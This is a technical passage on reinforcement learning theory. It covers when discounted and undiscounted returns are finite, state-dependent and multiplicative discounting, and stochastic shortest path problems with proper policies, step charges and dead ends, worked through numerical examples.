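The bound r_max/(1 − γ) requires a largest reward, and a model with infinitely many states may not have one. The discounted sum can still be finite if rewards grow slowly. For example, if the reward at step t is t, the sum is 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 at γ = 0.9. But if rewards grow by a factor g at each step, each term of the sum is γg times the previous one, and the sum is finite only if γg < 1.

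Suppose an agent holds a fund of 1 that grows by 5% per step, and it can withdraw the whole fund once, which ends the task. With discount factor γ, withdrawing after n steps is worth (1.05γ)ⁿ. If γ = 0.95, this is 0.9975ⁿ, so the agent should withdraw at once. If γ = 0.96, it is 1.008ⁿ, so waiting another step always increases the value, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Each withdrawal date then has a finite value, but these values have no upper limit, so no date is best.

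Even with γ = 0.95, where the objective is well defined, the Bellman equation again has false solutions. For a fund of size x, the equation is V(x) = max[x, 0.95 × V(1.05x)], and the correct solution is V(x) = x. But for x ≥ 1, V(x) = xᵏ with k ≈ 1.051 also solves it, because 0.95 × 1.05ᵏ = 1. The contraction argument does not exclude this solution because the difference between xᵏ and x is unbounded, so there is no largest difference d to shrink. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (Stachurski and Zhang, 2019) uses separate methods for unbounded rewards, including one for problems in which rewards scale with the size of the state.

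### The value of going round for ever

With bounded rewards, a cycle that the agent repeats for ever has a finite value, and a short formula gives it. Let the rewards in one round of n steps be r₁, …, rₙ, and let C be their discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ. The second round starts n steps later and is worth γⁿC, the third is worth γ²ⁿC, and so on. The total is

C + γⁿC + γ²ⁿC + … = C/(1 − γⁿ).

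In the two rooms, n = 2 and C = 2 + γb when the agent starts from A. If b = −1, circling forever is worth (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²), and leaving at once is worth 2 + 10γ.

| γ | Circle for ever | Leave at once | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 | leave |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 11.0 | leave |
| about 0.954 | 11.5 | 11.5 | equal |
| 0.99 | 50.8 | 11.9 | circle |
| 0.999 | 500.8 | 12.0 | circle |

Setting the two values equal gives 10γ² + 2γ − 11 = 0, so the break-even discount factor is (√444 − 2)/20 ≈ 0.954. Leaving after some laps is never better than both extremes. An agent that makes m laps and then leaves collects

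(1 − γ²ᵐ) × (value of circling for ever) + γ²ᵐ × (value of leaving at once),

which is a weighted average of the two.

Under discounting, a designer can also make the agent leave by raising the exit reward, which never works when b = −1 and γ = 1. An exit reward of 100 moves the break-even γ from 0.954 to about 0.995. But values are very sensitive to γ when it is close to 1. Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%. As γ approaches 1, the value of a repeated cycle is roughly its average reward per step divided by 1 − γ.

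Discounting can also give a losing cycle a positive value. With b = −3, each lap loses 1, but the gain of 2 comes one step before the loss of 3. From A, one lap is therefore worth 2 − 3γ, which is positive whenever γ is below 2/3. Suppose the exit is locked and the agent, standing outside room A, can stay out for a reward of 0 or go in. With γ = 0.5, circling forever from A is worth 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67, so the agent goes in, and its undiscounted total then falls without limit.

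Discounting makes the value of a cycle depend on where the agent starts, and even the sign may change. In this cycle, an agent starting from B takes the loss first, so a lap is worth −3 + 2γ, which is negative for every γ below 1. With the exit open, the agent therefore leaves for 10 whatever γ is.

Adding a discount factor keeps the total reward finite, but whether the best policy leaves a cycle depends on the size of γ.

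### Discount factors that change from step to step

White lets the discount factor depend on the transition instead of using a single γ for every step. Each factor γ(s, a, s′) can be any number from 0 to 1, and a reward's weight is the product of the factors on all the steps before it. A factor of 0 ends an episode, because every later reward then has a weight of 0. The agent can move straight from the goal to a new start, so the designer doesn't need to add an artificial final state.

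The agent's behaviour depends on where the designer sets the discount factor to 0. In one of White's examples, a taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination, with a reward of −1 for most steps and small penalties for turning. The designer wants to treat the pickup as a subgoal. If the factor is 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger on board, the taxi picks up the passenger, then repeatedly drives one square away and returns. Each return cuts off all later penalties, so returning appears to total only −2.6, a smaller penalty than driving to the destination. If the factor is 0 only for the pickup action, the taxi completes the trip with a total of −8. If the factor for that action is 0.1, the penalties after the pickup still count a little, so the taxi chooses a better approach and the total is −7.7.

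White proves that, for a fixed policy, the Bellman update is a contraction in a suitably weighted sense if the policy has a unique long-run distribution over states and sometimes takes a transition with a discount factor below 1. A planner compares many policies, so it needs a stronger guarantee. If the factor is 1 between the two rooms and 0 on leaving, rewards under the policy that never leaves are not discounted, and with b = −1 their total is again infinite.

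Stachurski and Zhang cite macroeconomic studies in which the discount factor temporarily reaches 1.02, or regularly exceeds 1, so that the interest rate hits its lower limit of zero. A return can still converge when some factors exceed 1. Suppose the factor is 1.1 on the way from A to B and 0.8 on the way back. Over one lap they multiply to 0.88, so each lap counts for 12% less than the one before. With b = −1, circling forever from A is worth (2 − 1.1)/(1 − 0.88) = 7.5. In general, the product of the factors round the cycle replaces γⁿ in the cycle formula, and it must be below 1.

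When the next state is random, a matrix replaces this product. Let B be the matrix whose entry for states i and j is the probability of moving from i to j times the discount factor on that move. The entries of Bⁿ are the total weights that remain after n steps, and they shrink to zero as n grows exactly when the spectral radius of B is below 1. For the lap with factors 1.1 and 0.8, the eigenvalues are ±√0.88, so the spectral radius is about 0.938.

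It isn't enough for the average factor to be below 1. Suppose the factor depends on conditions outside the agent's control, 1.1 in good periods and 0.8 in bad ones, and that each kind of period continues for another step with probability p. Then

B = [ 1.1p, 1.1(1 − p) ; 0.8(1 − p), 0.8p ],

where the semicolon separates the rows.

| Probability p that conditions persist | Spectral radius | Value of a constant reward of 1 per step |
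|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict alternation) | 0.938 | finite |
| 0.5 (independent steps) | 0.950 | finite |
| 6/7 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.95 | 1.053 | infinite |

In all four cases, half the steps are good in the long run, so the average factor is 0.95 and the product of the factors goes to zero in almost every run. But when good periods last, a few runs stay at 1.1 for so long that their products dominate the expected value. Stachurski and Zhang note that if the factors are independent from step to step, only their mean matters.

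Stachurski and Zhang state the condition as eventual discounting, which requires that for some number of steps n, the expected product of n discount factors is below 1 from every starting condition. If this holds, rewards are bounded, and the problem meets some continuity conditions (which hold automatically in finite models), then the best value is finite and is the only solution of the Bellman equation in the class of functions they consider. An optimal policy also exists, and both value iteration and policy iteration converge. They add that eventual discounting is also necessary in many cases.

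The proof changes in one respect because, with a factor of 1.1, a single Bellman update can make an error larger and so is not a contraction in the ordinary sense. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) shows that k updates multiply the vector of errors by at most Bᵏ, which goes to zero if the spectral radius of B is below 1, so some number of updates taken together is a contraction. Toda proves uniqueness more directly by measuring the distance between two value functions with a vector, which has one number for each external condition, instead of a single number.

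Growth and discounting combine in the same way. Toda considers an asset whose dividend grows by a factor G per period and whose future payments investors discount by a factor m per period. If m and G are constant, the ratio of price to dividend is mG/(1 − mG) when mG is below 1. With m = 0.95 and 3% growth, the ratio is about 45.5. With 6% growth, mG is 1.007 and no finite price exists. If m and G vary across several states, Toda proves that the price is finite if and only if the matrix of transition probabilities, each multiplied by the corresponding m and G, has a spectral radius below 1.

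These theorems assume that the agent cannot influence the discount factor. If it can repeat a cycle whose discount factors multiply to 1.1 and then leave for a reward of 10, n laps multiply the value of that reward by 1.1ⁿ, so the optimal value is infinite even if every step on the cycle has a reward of 0.

### Can a rational agent have a factor above 1?

Pitis asks which discount factors are compatible with rational preferences. The agent has preferences over prospects, each a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and over lotteries on prospects. The first four of his seven axioms are the usual ones of expected utility theory. If the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q, it does not also prefer q to p (asymmetry). If it does not prefer p to q, or q to r, it does not prefer p to r (negative transitivity). Mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, preserves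 a preference between them (independence). If q ranks strictly between p and r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse (continuity). These four axioms hold exactly when the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function U.

The other three concern time:

- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: the agent is indifferent between two policies that produce the same process from the current state, even if they differ in situations that can't arise.
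- Dynamic consistency: if the agent prefers one plan to another for the time after an action, it has the same preference before and after taking that action.
- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows a policy for n steps and then switches to some other policy, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

Pitis also assumes that preferences depend only on the current state, not on the time or the history. He then proves that for every state s, action a and later policy Π,

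U(s, then a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[ U(s′, Π) ],

with Γ(s, a) > 0. By dynamic consistency, utility before the action and expected utility after it rank all later policies in the same way. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries in the same way can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. The constant is the reward R and the multiplier is the discount factor Γ. Nothing in this argument keeps Γ below 1. Only horizon continuity restricts it, and for finitely many states, under a mild assumption about the range of possible utilities, it implies that the matrix of Γ times transition probabilities has powers that go to zero. This is the spectral-radius condition again.

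Constant discounting with γ < 1 satisfies all seven axioms, but so do some preferences that no constant γ can express. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with high, middle and low paths. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Staying forever on the high path has utility 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100. From the middle path, jumping immediately has utility 80 and jumping one step later has utility 70. From the high path, jumping down twice without delay has utility 70, and waiting one step before the two jumps has utility 60.

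With a constant γ, the reward for one step must then be 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ) per step, so staying on it for ever would be worth 10 more than staying on the high path, for every γ. But the assigned utilities make it worth 50 less. Discount factors of 0.5 for staying on the high path, 0.875 for staying on the middle path and 0.9 elsewhere reproduce all the assigned utilities.

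To show that a factor can exceed 1, Pitis changes the high path so that the agent slips down to the middle path half the time, and raises the factor for trying to stay there to 1.2. A step on the high path has a reward of 25, and after a slip the agent can get 80. The utility of always trying to stay satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80),

so U = 182.5. A run that never slips would have an infinite discounted total, but it has probability 0. The weight on staying shrinks by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 per step, as in the game with a forced exit.

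Richard Meyer (1976) and Larry Epstein (1983) had derived a similar equation and concluded that the factor can never exceed 1. In their frameworks, the agent has preferences over arbitrary sequences of states and actions, and the utilities of these sequences are bounded. If a step had Γ > 1, its reward would have to be 0, because otherwise repeating it forever would have no finite utility. Putting n copies of that step before a sequence with non-zero utility u would then give a utility of Γⁿu, which grows without limit as n increases and contradicts the assumption that utilities are bounded.

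Pitis replies that his agent compares prospects rather than single sequences, so a sequence need not have a finite utility. Even if every plausible sequence needed a finite utility, the argument would still require the agent to evaluate impossible sequences. For example, a chess program has no reason to rank a game in which White plays the same pawn to e4 on every move.

The reply is convincing for steps that the agent can't repeat at will, such as those of the slippery path or the lap with factors 1.1 and 0.8. If a step leads from a state back to itself with certainty, the repeated sequence is possible, and horizon continuity itself then requires Γ < 1. Both positions therefore require the product of the factors to be below 1 around any cycle that the agent can follow. They differ only on whether each single factor must also be below 1.

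Designers can often still use a constant γ. Pitis shows that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct utility both to the best policy and to taking any single action and then following the best policy. This reward is U*(s, a) − γ × E[U*(s′)], where U* is the utility under the best policy. But it may rank other policies wrongly. On the cliff with γ = 0.9, staying on the middle path gets a value of −20 and staying on the high path gets −30, although their utilities are 0 and 50. This could mislead an agent that never finds the best policy.

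### Rewards that multiply

In some problems, such as compound interest or population growth, rewards multiply instead of adding up. Each multiplied reward acts like a discount factor, possibly above 1, on a single final reward, so whether the product is finite depends on growth in the same way.

A forced exit is then no longer enough. In an example from *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, the agent gets a reward of 3 on each visit to a state, then stays there with probability 1/2 or moves on to a final state with reward 1. It makes two visits on average, so added rewards would total 6. But each further visit triples the product and only halves the probability, so the expected product is

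3/2 + (3/2)² + (3/2)³ + … = ∞.

The value x of the first state should satisfy x = 3 × (x/2 + 1/2), but the only solution is −3, which is impossible for a product of positive numbers. With a reward of 1.5, the equation correctly gives x = 3. The paper proves that, in general, if the values of the recurrent states are finite, the expected product is finite exactly when the equations for the transient states have a non-negative solution.

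Among recurrent states, the long-run behaviour of the product depends on the average logarithm of the reward per step. If this average is negative, the product goes to 0 in almost every run, and if it is positive, the product goes to infinity. If it is zero, the product stays within fixed limits when the rewards around every cycle multiply to exactly 1, and otherwise swings between values near 0 and arbitrarily large ones, like the running total in a gambling component.

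The limit of the expected product can differ from the product in a typical run. The paper describes a plant population that grows by 30% in a good year and shrinks by 25% in a bad one, with equal probability. Its expected size grows by 2.5% a year. But one good year and one bad year multiply it by 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975, so the population dies out in almost every run. The product's limit therefore has expected value 0, while the expected product after n years goes to infinity as n grows.

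*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem for a learning agent. The agent starts with a wealth of 100 and stakes a fraction of its current wealth on each toss of a fair coin, winning 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. Staking everything maximises expected wealth, which then grows by 5% per round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so almost every agent that does this ends up close to zero. In the paper's experiment with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the learned policies did less damage than staking everything but still lost wealth overall. Staking a quarter would have multiplied wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125 for each win and loss.

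Discounting does not solve this problem. Expected wealth can grow by 5% per round, so the expected discounted winnings are bounded only if γ is below 1/1.05 ≈ 0.952. Even then, staking everything maximises them, because a larger stake raises the expected winnings in every round. Baumann and colleagues say that how discounting relates to the gap between average and typical runs is an open question for reinforcement learning.

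Taking logarithms turns products into sums, but it also changes the objective. In another example from *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, one action gives a guaranteed reward of 4, and the other leads to a state with reward 2 that the agent visits again with probability 2/5 after each visit. The second action has the higher expected product (6 against 4), but the first has the higher expected base-2 logarithm (2 against 5/3). Maximising the logarithm would be the safer choice for the gambler with the coin, but it cannot be used to compute the best expected product.

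### Exponential utility

Multiplied rewards also arise when an agent adds up its rewards but values the total w by an exponential utility function, either xʷ with x > 1 if it seeks risk or −xʷ with x < 1 if it avoids risk. Each reward r then contributes a factor of xʳ, because x^(r₁ + r₂) = x^(r₁) · x^(r₂). Liu and Koenig therefore compute expected utilities from the powers of a matrix whose entries are transition probabilities times xʳ. The contributions from the transient states have a finite sum exactly when the powers of the submatrix for those states go to zero.

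In the earlier game that pays 1 per round and continues with probability 0.9, suppose the utility is 1.1ʷ. Each further round then multiplies the contribution to expected utility by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, and the expected utility is 0.11/(1 − 0.99) = 11. With utility 2ʷ, the factor is 1.8 and the expected utility is infinite. In the earlier example from Liu and Koenig, with utility −(1/2)ʷ, the two policies tie at −∞ because neither factor is below 1. The factor is 1/2 × 2 = 1 for a cost of 1 per step and 1/2 × 4 = 2 for a cost of 2.

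If the growth factor is exactly 1, the expected utility may also fail to converge. Liu and Koenig describe a three-state problem in which the expected utility after T steps keeps alternating between values close to 2.33 and 2.67 as T grows. The expected total reward is well defined in this problem, so a condition that is sufficient for total reward is too weak to guarantee that the expected exponential utility exists. They prove that it exists for stationary policies under stronger conditions, but only conjecture this for policies that use the history.

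Discounting restores the bound here too, since a bounded total has a bounded utility, but it can remove the guarantee of a stationary best policy. Suppose an agent in a single room chooses at every step between a certain reward of 4 and a coin toss for 10 or nothing, with utility −(1/2)ʷ and γ = 0.9. At first, the risk of getting nothing outweighs the toss's higher mean. But discounting shrinks later stakes, and an exponential utility is almost linear for small stakes, so the mean matters increasingly. The best policy takes the certain reward for 21 steps and tosses the coin from the 22nd, although the agent is in the same room throughout.

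## When can a task with a goal go without discounting?

Discounting keeps every total finite, but it can make never reaching the goal optimal. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of −1 for every step it drives, and can finish its delivery at any time for a final reward of −20. With γ = 0.9, driving forever gives a total of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, which is better than −20, so the robot never delivers. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) raises this objection to discounting in planning problems. Without discounting, driving forever gives a total of −∞, so delivering at once is best.

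A stochastic shortest path problem relies on the goal, rather than a discount factor, to keep the total reward finite. It is an MDP with finitely many states and γ = 1. One state is the goal, where the agent stays for ever and collects no further reward. The name comes from the version in which the agent minimises the total cost of its route and chance affects where each move leads. J. H. Eaton and Lotfi Zadeh first formulated the problem in 1962, for a pursuer that has to catch a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time. Each of their states combined the positions of the pursuer and the target, so catching the moving target meant reaching a fixed goal.

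### Proper policies

A stationary policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. With n states, it is enough to check that the agent has some chance of arriving within n steps, wherever it starts. Let ρ < 1 be the largest probability, over all starting states, that the agent is still on its way after n steps. After kn steps, this probability is at most ρᵏ, so the expected number of steps is at most

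n + nρ + nρ² + … = n/(1 − ρ).

Every proper policy therefore takes a finite expected time and has a finite value. This bound doesn't apply to the policy of playing the fair game until ahead by K, because that policy depends on the score, which is not part of the state, and so isn't stationary.

An improper policy has at least one group of recurrent states away from the goal. An agent that enters this group never leaves it.

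### The two assumptions

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991), make two assumptions about the available policies. Ho, Singh and Guo (2026), in *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, restate them for rewards:

- Reachability: at least one stationary policy is proper.
- Infinite loss: every improper stationary policy has value −∞ from at least one state.

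If moves are deterministic, reachability means that every state has a path to the goal, and infinite loss means that every cycle away from the goal has negative total reward. With finitely many actions, the two assumptions guarantee that some proper policy is optimal among all policies, and that the optimal values are the only solution of the Bellman equation with value 0 at the goal.

The proof shows what each assumption does. For a stationary policy π, let

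(T_π V)(s) = r(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

and suppose that some finite list of values satisfies V ≤ T_π V in every state. Applying this inequality t times gives

V(s) ≤ E[ r₁ + … + r_t ] + E[ V(state after t steps) ].

The last term is bounded. If π were improper, infinite loss would make the expected sum of rewards go to −∞ from some state, contradicting the inequality. So π must be proper. Because the agent then reaches the goal, the last term goes to 0, and so V is at most the value of π.

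Because the goal is reachable, there is a proper policy π₀, with values V₀. Let π be the policy that, in each state, chooses an action maximising r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V₀(s′), keeping π₀'s action if it ties. Then V₀ ≤ T_π V₀, so by the argument above π is proper and at least as good as π₀. If π differs from π₀, it is strictly better in some state. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so repeating this step eventually leaves the policy unchanged, and the values of that policy solve the Bellman equation.

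The equation has only one solution. If V and W both solve it, the policies that pick the maximising actions under V and under W are both proper, and V and W are their values. If π is the policy for W, then V ≥ T_π V because V is a maximum over all actions, and applying T_π repeatedly gives V ≥ W. Exchanging V and W gives W ≥ V, so the two are equal.

No policy is worth more than the solution V, even if it changes over time. Over t steps, a policy can collect at most the best total for a task with t steps, which backward induction finds. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that this best total converges to V as t grows.

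### Testing the two rooms

In the two rooms, reachability holds for every b because the agent can always leave from B. Whether infinite loss holds depends on the policy that never leaves.

| b | Value of circling for ever from A | Infinite loss holds? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +∞ | no | no finite best value |
| −2 | 0 (lower limit) | no | leaving is best, but the Bellman equation has false solutions |
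| −3 | −∞ | yes | leaving is best, and V(B) = 10 is the only solution |

With b = −2, the proof fails at the step that relies on infinite loss. The false values V(A) = 52 and V(B) = 50 satisfy V ≤ T_π V for the circling policy, which is improper. But the policy's running total never falls to −∞, so there is no contradiction. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give a similar example and point out that circling is not optimal in it. An improper policy with a finite value can make the solution non-unique even if no maximiser would choose that policy.

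They note that their theorem does not cover a class of problems for this reason. In an optimal stopping problem, the agent receives a nonzero reward only when it stops, so never stopping is worth 0, not −∞. The same is true for the robot that earns 1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise, and for the fair game, where an agent that always plays another round has an expected running total of 0.

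The cellar under room B violates reachability instead, because no policy reaches the exit from there. No policy is therefore proper, whatever the value of b.

### What replaces the contraction

The uniqueness proof for discounted problems relied on a Bellman update that shrinks every difference between two lists of values. An undiscounted update also does this if every stationary policy is proper, provided that one measures differences in the right units. Let N(s) be the largest expected number of steps to the goal from s under any policy, and suppose that V and W differ by at most d × N(s) in each state. Any action uses up one step, so the expected value of N at the next state is at most N(s) − 1. After one update, the difference is therefore at most

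d × (N(s) − 1) ≤ d × N(s) × (1 − 1/N_max),

where N_max is the largest N(s). Discounting, read as a random ending, is the special case N_max = 1/(1 − γ), where the factor 1 − 1/N_max equals γ.

When an improper policy is available, the update may not be a contraction, even if both assumptions hold. In an example from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, an agent in a single room can stay for a reward of −1 or leave for −2. The update is V → max[V − 1, −2], so two values above −1 both fall by 1 and their difference doesn't change. Repeated updates still reach the correct value of −2 from any start, but a planner that starts from V = 1,000 needs 1,002 updates.

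### How large must a step charge be?

Checking that every improper policy has infinite loss can be laborious, so many goal problems avoid the check by putting a positive cost on every step. Francis-Staite (2022), in *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments*, usually assumes that every action costs at least some minimum amount above zero. From some state, an improper policy then has a positive probability of accumulating cost forever, so its value there is −∞. Francis-Staite also justifies the assumption on practical grounds, since real actions usually have some cost to the user, if only in time.

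If some steps also give rewards, the penalty per step must be large enough to make the total reward of every cycle away from the goal negative. A penalty of c per step lowers the total reward of a cycle with n steps from C to C − nc, which is negative exactly when c > C/n. So c must exceed the highest average reward per step on any cycle away from the goal.

| b | Average reward per move on the cycle | Charges that make the cycle unprofitable |
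|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/2 | c > 1/2 |
| −2 | 0 | any c > 0 |
| −3 | −1/2 | no charge necessary |

With b = −1 and c = 0.6, each lap lowers the total by 0.2. An agent that leaves immediately makes two moves and collects 12 − 1.2 = 10.8, which is now the best total.

When moves have random outcomes, the per-step charge c must exceed the best long-run average reward per step in any end component away from the goal. For the lottery with w = 3, this average was 1/6. For the fair game it is 0, so any positive charge is enough. The expected total charge for waiting to be ahead by K is then infinite, and the agent does best to leave at once. The game with the 10% exit has no such component, so it needs no charge.

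A designer who doesn't know the cycles can set the charge above the largest reward for any move that cannot end the task. This is always enough, because every move in a cycle the agent could repeat forever then has a negative reward. In the two rooms, this means a charge above 2, although anything above 0.5 is enough when b = −1.

But too large a charge changes what the agent does. A policy's total expected charge is c times its expected number of steps, so a higher c favours shorter routes. Suppose room A also has an emergency exit with a reward of 0. Using it at once is worth −c, and leaving through B is worth 12 − 2c, so the agent takes the emergency exit if c > 12. With b = −1, the agent goes to B and leaves from there only if c is between 1/2 and 12.

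### Zero cycles and the best proper policy

If the best cycle has a value of 0, any positive charge restores infinite loss. Bertsekas and Yu use this to extend the theory to problems with such cycles. They keep reachability but replace infinite loss with the weaker assumption that the best value V* is finite in every state. The extended theory covers the two rooms when b = −2 but not when b = −1.

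Their argument adds a charge of δ > 0 to every step and then lets δ shrink. Since V* is finite, no group of recurrent states away from the goal can have a positive average reward. The charge makes all these averages negative, so every improper policy now has value −∞ from some state, and the theorem of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis applies. A proper policy loses only δ times its expected number of steps, which goes to 0 with δ. The best value of the charged problem therefore converges to the best value that proper policies can achieve in the original problem, written V̂ here. With finitely many actions, some proper policy attains V̂. (Both this method and the Bellman equation's other solutions matter again for planning algorithms.)

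V̂ can be lower than V*. Suppose b = −2 and leaving B gives a reward of −5 instead of 10. From A, leaving at once is worth 2 − 5 = −3. Circling for ever is worth 0 under the lower limit, the convention that matches Bertsekas and Yu's definition of cost. So V*(A) = 0 and V̂(A) = −3, and the best policy overall never reaches the exit. With a charge of δ, leaving at once is worth −3 − 2δ and circling is worth −∞, so even the smallest charge lowers the best value from 0 to just below −3.

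The right standard is V̂ if the agent has to finish and V* if it doesn't. The delivery robot has to finish, because a policy that never delivers is useless even if it is optimal. An investor may decline a deal, so never acting is a legitimate choice.

The two values are equal if V̂ is at least 0 in every state. Applying the Bellman update t times to a list of zeros gives the highest total any policy can get over t steps. Applying it to V̂ instead gives a result at least as high, since V̂ ≥ 0, and this result is V̂ itself, because V̂ solves the Bellman equation. So no policy is worth more than V̂. Bertsekas and Yu mention searching several sites for a valuable object. Searching costs money, but the agent can stop at any site for a reward of zero or more, so V̂ can't be negative and the agent can do as well by eventually stopping as by following any other policy.

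### Rewards of a single sign

Before 1991, the general theory of undiscounted problems covered only rewards that all have the same sign. David Blackwell studied nonnegative rewards in 1965, and Ralph Strauch studied nonpositive rewards in 1966. In both models the running total can only move in one direction, so every policy has a defined value, though it may be infinite. These models don't need a goal, but they don't cover the two-room example, where the agent gains 2 on one move and may lose 3 on the next.

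Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, summarises what Strauch's model guarantees. Restated for rewards:

- V* solves the Bellman equation and is the largest nonpositive solution.
- For every ε > 0, some policy comes within ε of V* in every state.
- A stationary policy is optimal if and only if it picks a maximising action under V* in every state.

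With finitely many actions, a maximising action always exists, so there is a stationary optimal policy. For nonnegative rewards, Bertsekas and Yu cite the weaker result that V* is the only solution of the Bellman equation between 0 and V*, and that repeated updates from 0 converge to it. V* is therefore the smallest nonnegative solution.

The one-room example shows both rules. The agent can wait for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of c, and every number from c upwards solves the Bellman equation. With c = 10, the rewards are nonnegative and the correct value is the smallest solution, 10. With c = −5, the rewards are nonpositive and the correct value is the largest nonpositive solution, 0, because the agent can wait for ever.

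In the nonnegative case, picking a maximising action under V* does not guarantee an optimal policy. With c = 10, waiting has the value 0 + V* = 10, the same as leaving, yet an agent that always waits collects nothing. The reason lies in the equation that a maximising policy satisfies:

V*(s) = E[ r₁ + … + r_t ] + E[ V*(state after t steps) ].

If rewards are nonpositive, the last term is at most 0, so the rewards the agent has collected sum to at least V*(s). If rewards are nonnegative, the last term may stay positive for ever, representing future reward that the agent never collects.

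The sign also affects whether avoiding the goal can pay.

| | Nonnegative rewards (Blackwell) | Nonpositive rewards (Strauch) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible infinite value | +∞ | −∞ |
| V* among the solutions of the Bellman equation | smallest nonnegative solution | largest nonpositive solution |
| Policy that picks maximising actions under V* | may be worth less than V* | always optimal |
| Can an improper policy beat every proper one, if V* is finite and a proper policy exists? | no | yes |

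The "no" in the last row follows from the result about V̂, because proper policies can't have negative values when all rewards are nonnegative. For the robot in the maze, a policy that is sure to escape is therefore as good as any other. If the robot instead gets a negative reward for opening doors and zero reward for standing still, standing still may be best.

### Why the number of actions matters

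Both assumptions can hold in a problem that has no best policy. In a variant of the blackmailer's dilemma, the victim doesn't pay the demand that ends the process. If the blackmailer always demands p, with 0 < p ≤ 1, and the victim refuses for good with probability p² each time, the value W satisfies

W = (1 − p²)(p + W), and hence W = (1 − p²)/p.

This is p less than the earlier 1/p, because the blackmailer misses the last payment.

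| Demand p | Expected number of demands, 1/p² | Expected total, (1 − p²)/p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 99.99 |

Every stationary policy is proper, so reachability holds, and infinite loss holds trivially because there are no improper policies. Yet no fixed demand is best, as in the earlier version. If the blackmailer could demand only multiples of 0.01, there would be 100 possible demands, and 0.01 would be the best.

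Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis allow an infinite set of actions if it is compact (for a range of numbers, bounded and including its endpoints) and if rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the action. The blackmailer's range is not compact because it excludes the endpoint 0. Adding 0 makes it compact but violates the infinite-loss condition, because a blackmailer who always demands 0 is never refused and collects 0 for ever.

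A step charge repairs this. If each demand costs the blackmailer 0.05, demanding 0 for ever is worth −∞, so both assumptions hold on the compact range from 0 to 1. A fixed demand is now worth

(1 − p²)/p − 0.05/p²,

which is highest at p ≈ 0.099, where it is about 4.9. By the theorem, no policy that varies its demands can do better, although without the charge such a policy could earn an infinite expected total.

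A compact set of actions does not guarantee an optimal policy unless policies that never reach the goal incur infinite loss, even if the supremum of the values is finite. In an example from Bertsekas and Yu, the agent chooses a number u from 0 to 1, inclusive, and receives a reward of −u. With probability √u it moves to a second room, where exiting gives a reward of 1; otherwise it chooses again. If it always chooses the same u > 0, it needs 1/√u attempts on average and loses √u in total, so the policy is worth 1 − √u. This value is 0.9 for u = 0.01 and 0.99 for u = 0.0001. At u = 0 the agent never moves and receives no reward. No policy attains the supremum of 1, and policies whose values approach 1 converge to one that is worth 0.

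### Dead ends

In many tasks the agent may end up in a state from which it can't reach the goal. If the agent can be sure of avoiding these dead ends, the planner can remove them and every action that might lead to one, as Guillot and Stauffer do. This doesn't help if every route to the goal risks a dead end, because the starting state would be removed too.

Suppose a rover has to cross a slope and receives a reward of −1 per step. The short route takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability 90%, and the long route takes 500 steps and succeeds with probability 91%. Each route takes the same number of steps whether or not the crossing succeeds, but a rover that fails is stuck forever and keeps receiving −1 per step. Both routes therefore have value −∞, as does any route with a nonzero chance of failure. The same per-step penalty that makes cycles unattractive causes this tie. If a stuck rover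 received zero reward instead, every route would have a finite value, but getting stuck would be no worse for the rover's total reward than arriving.

One remedy is to let a stuck rover end the task with a finite penalty D instead of being penalised forever. Every state then has a path to an end, either at the goal or through the penalty D. A policy that always takes an action with a chance of shortening this path is proper, so reachability holds again. The short route is worth −10 − 0.1D and the long route −500 − 0.09D.

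| Penalty D | Short route | Long route | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −110 | −590 | short |
| 49,000 | −4,910 | −4,910 | equal |
| 100,000 | −10,010 | −9,500 | long |

A penalty of D for failure makes each percentage point of success probability worth D/100. Discounting also imposes a finite penalty, but implicitly. At γ = 0.99, a reward of −1 per step forever has a discounted total of −100, which may not reflect how bad the designer considers failure.

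Another way to add a penalty is to let the agent give up in any state, not just when it is stuck. Bertsekas (2016) suggests this in *Robust Shortest Path Planning and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* for problems where an opponent, rather than chance, picks the outcome of each action. A proper policy in these problems never visits a state twice, so its cost is at most the number of states times the largest cost of a move. If the penalty is above this bound, the agent never gains by giving up when it could have guaranteed success.

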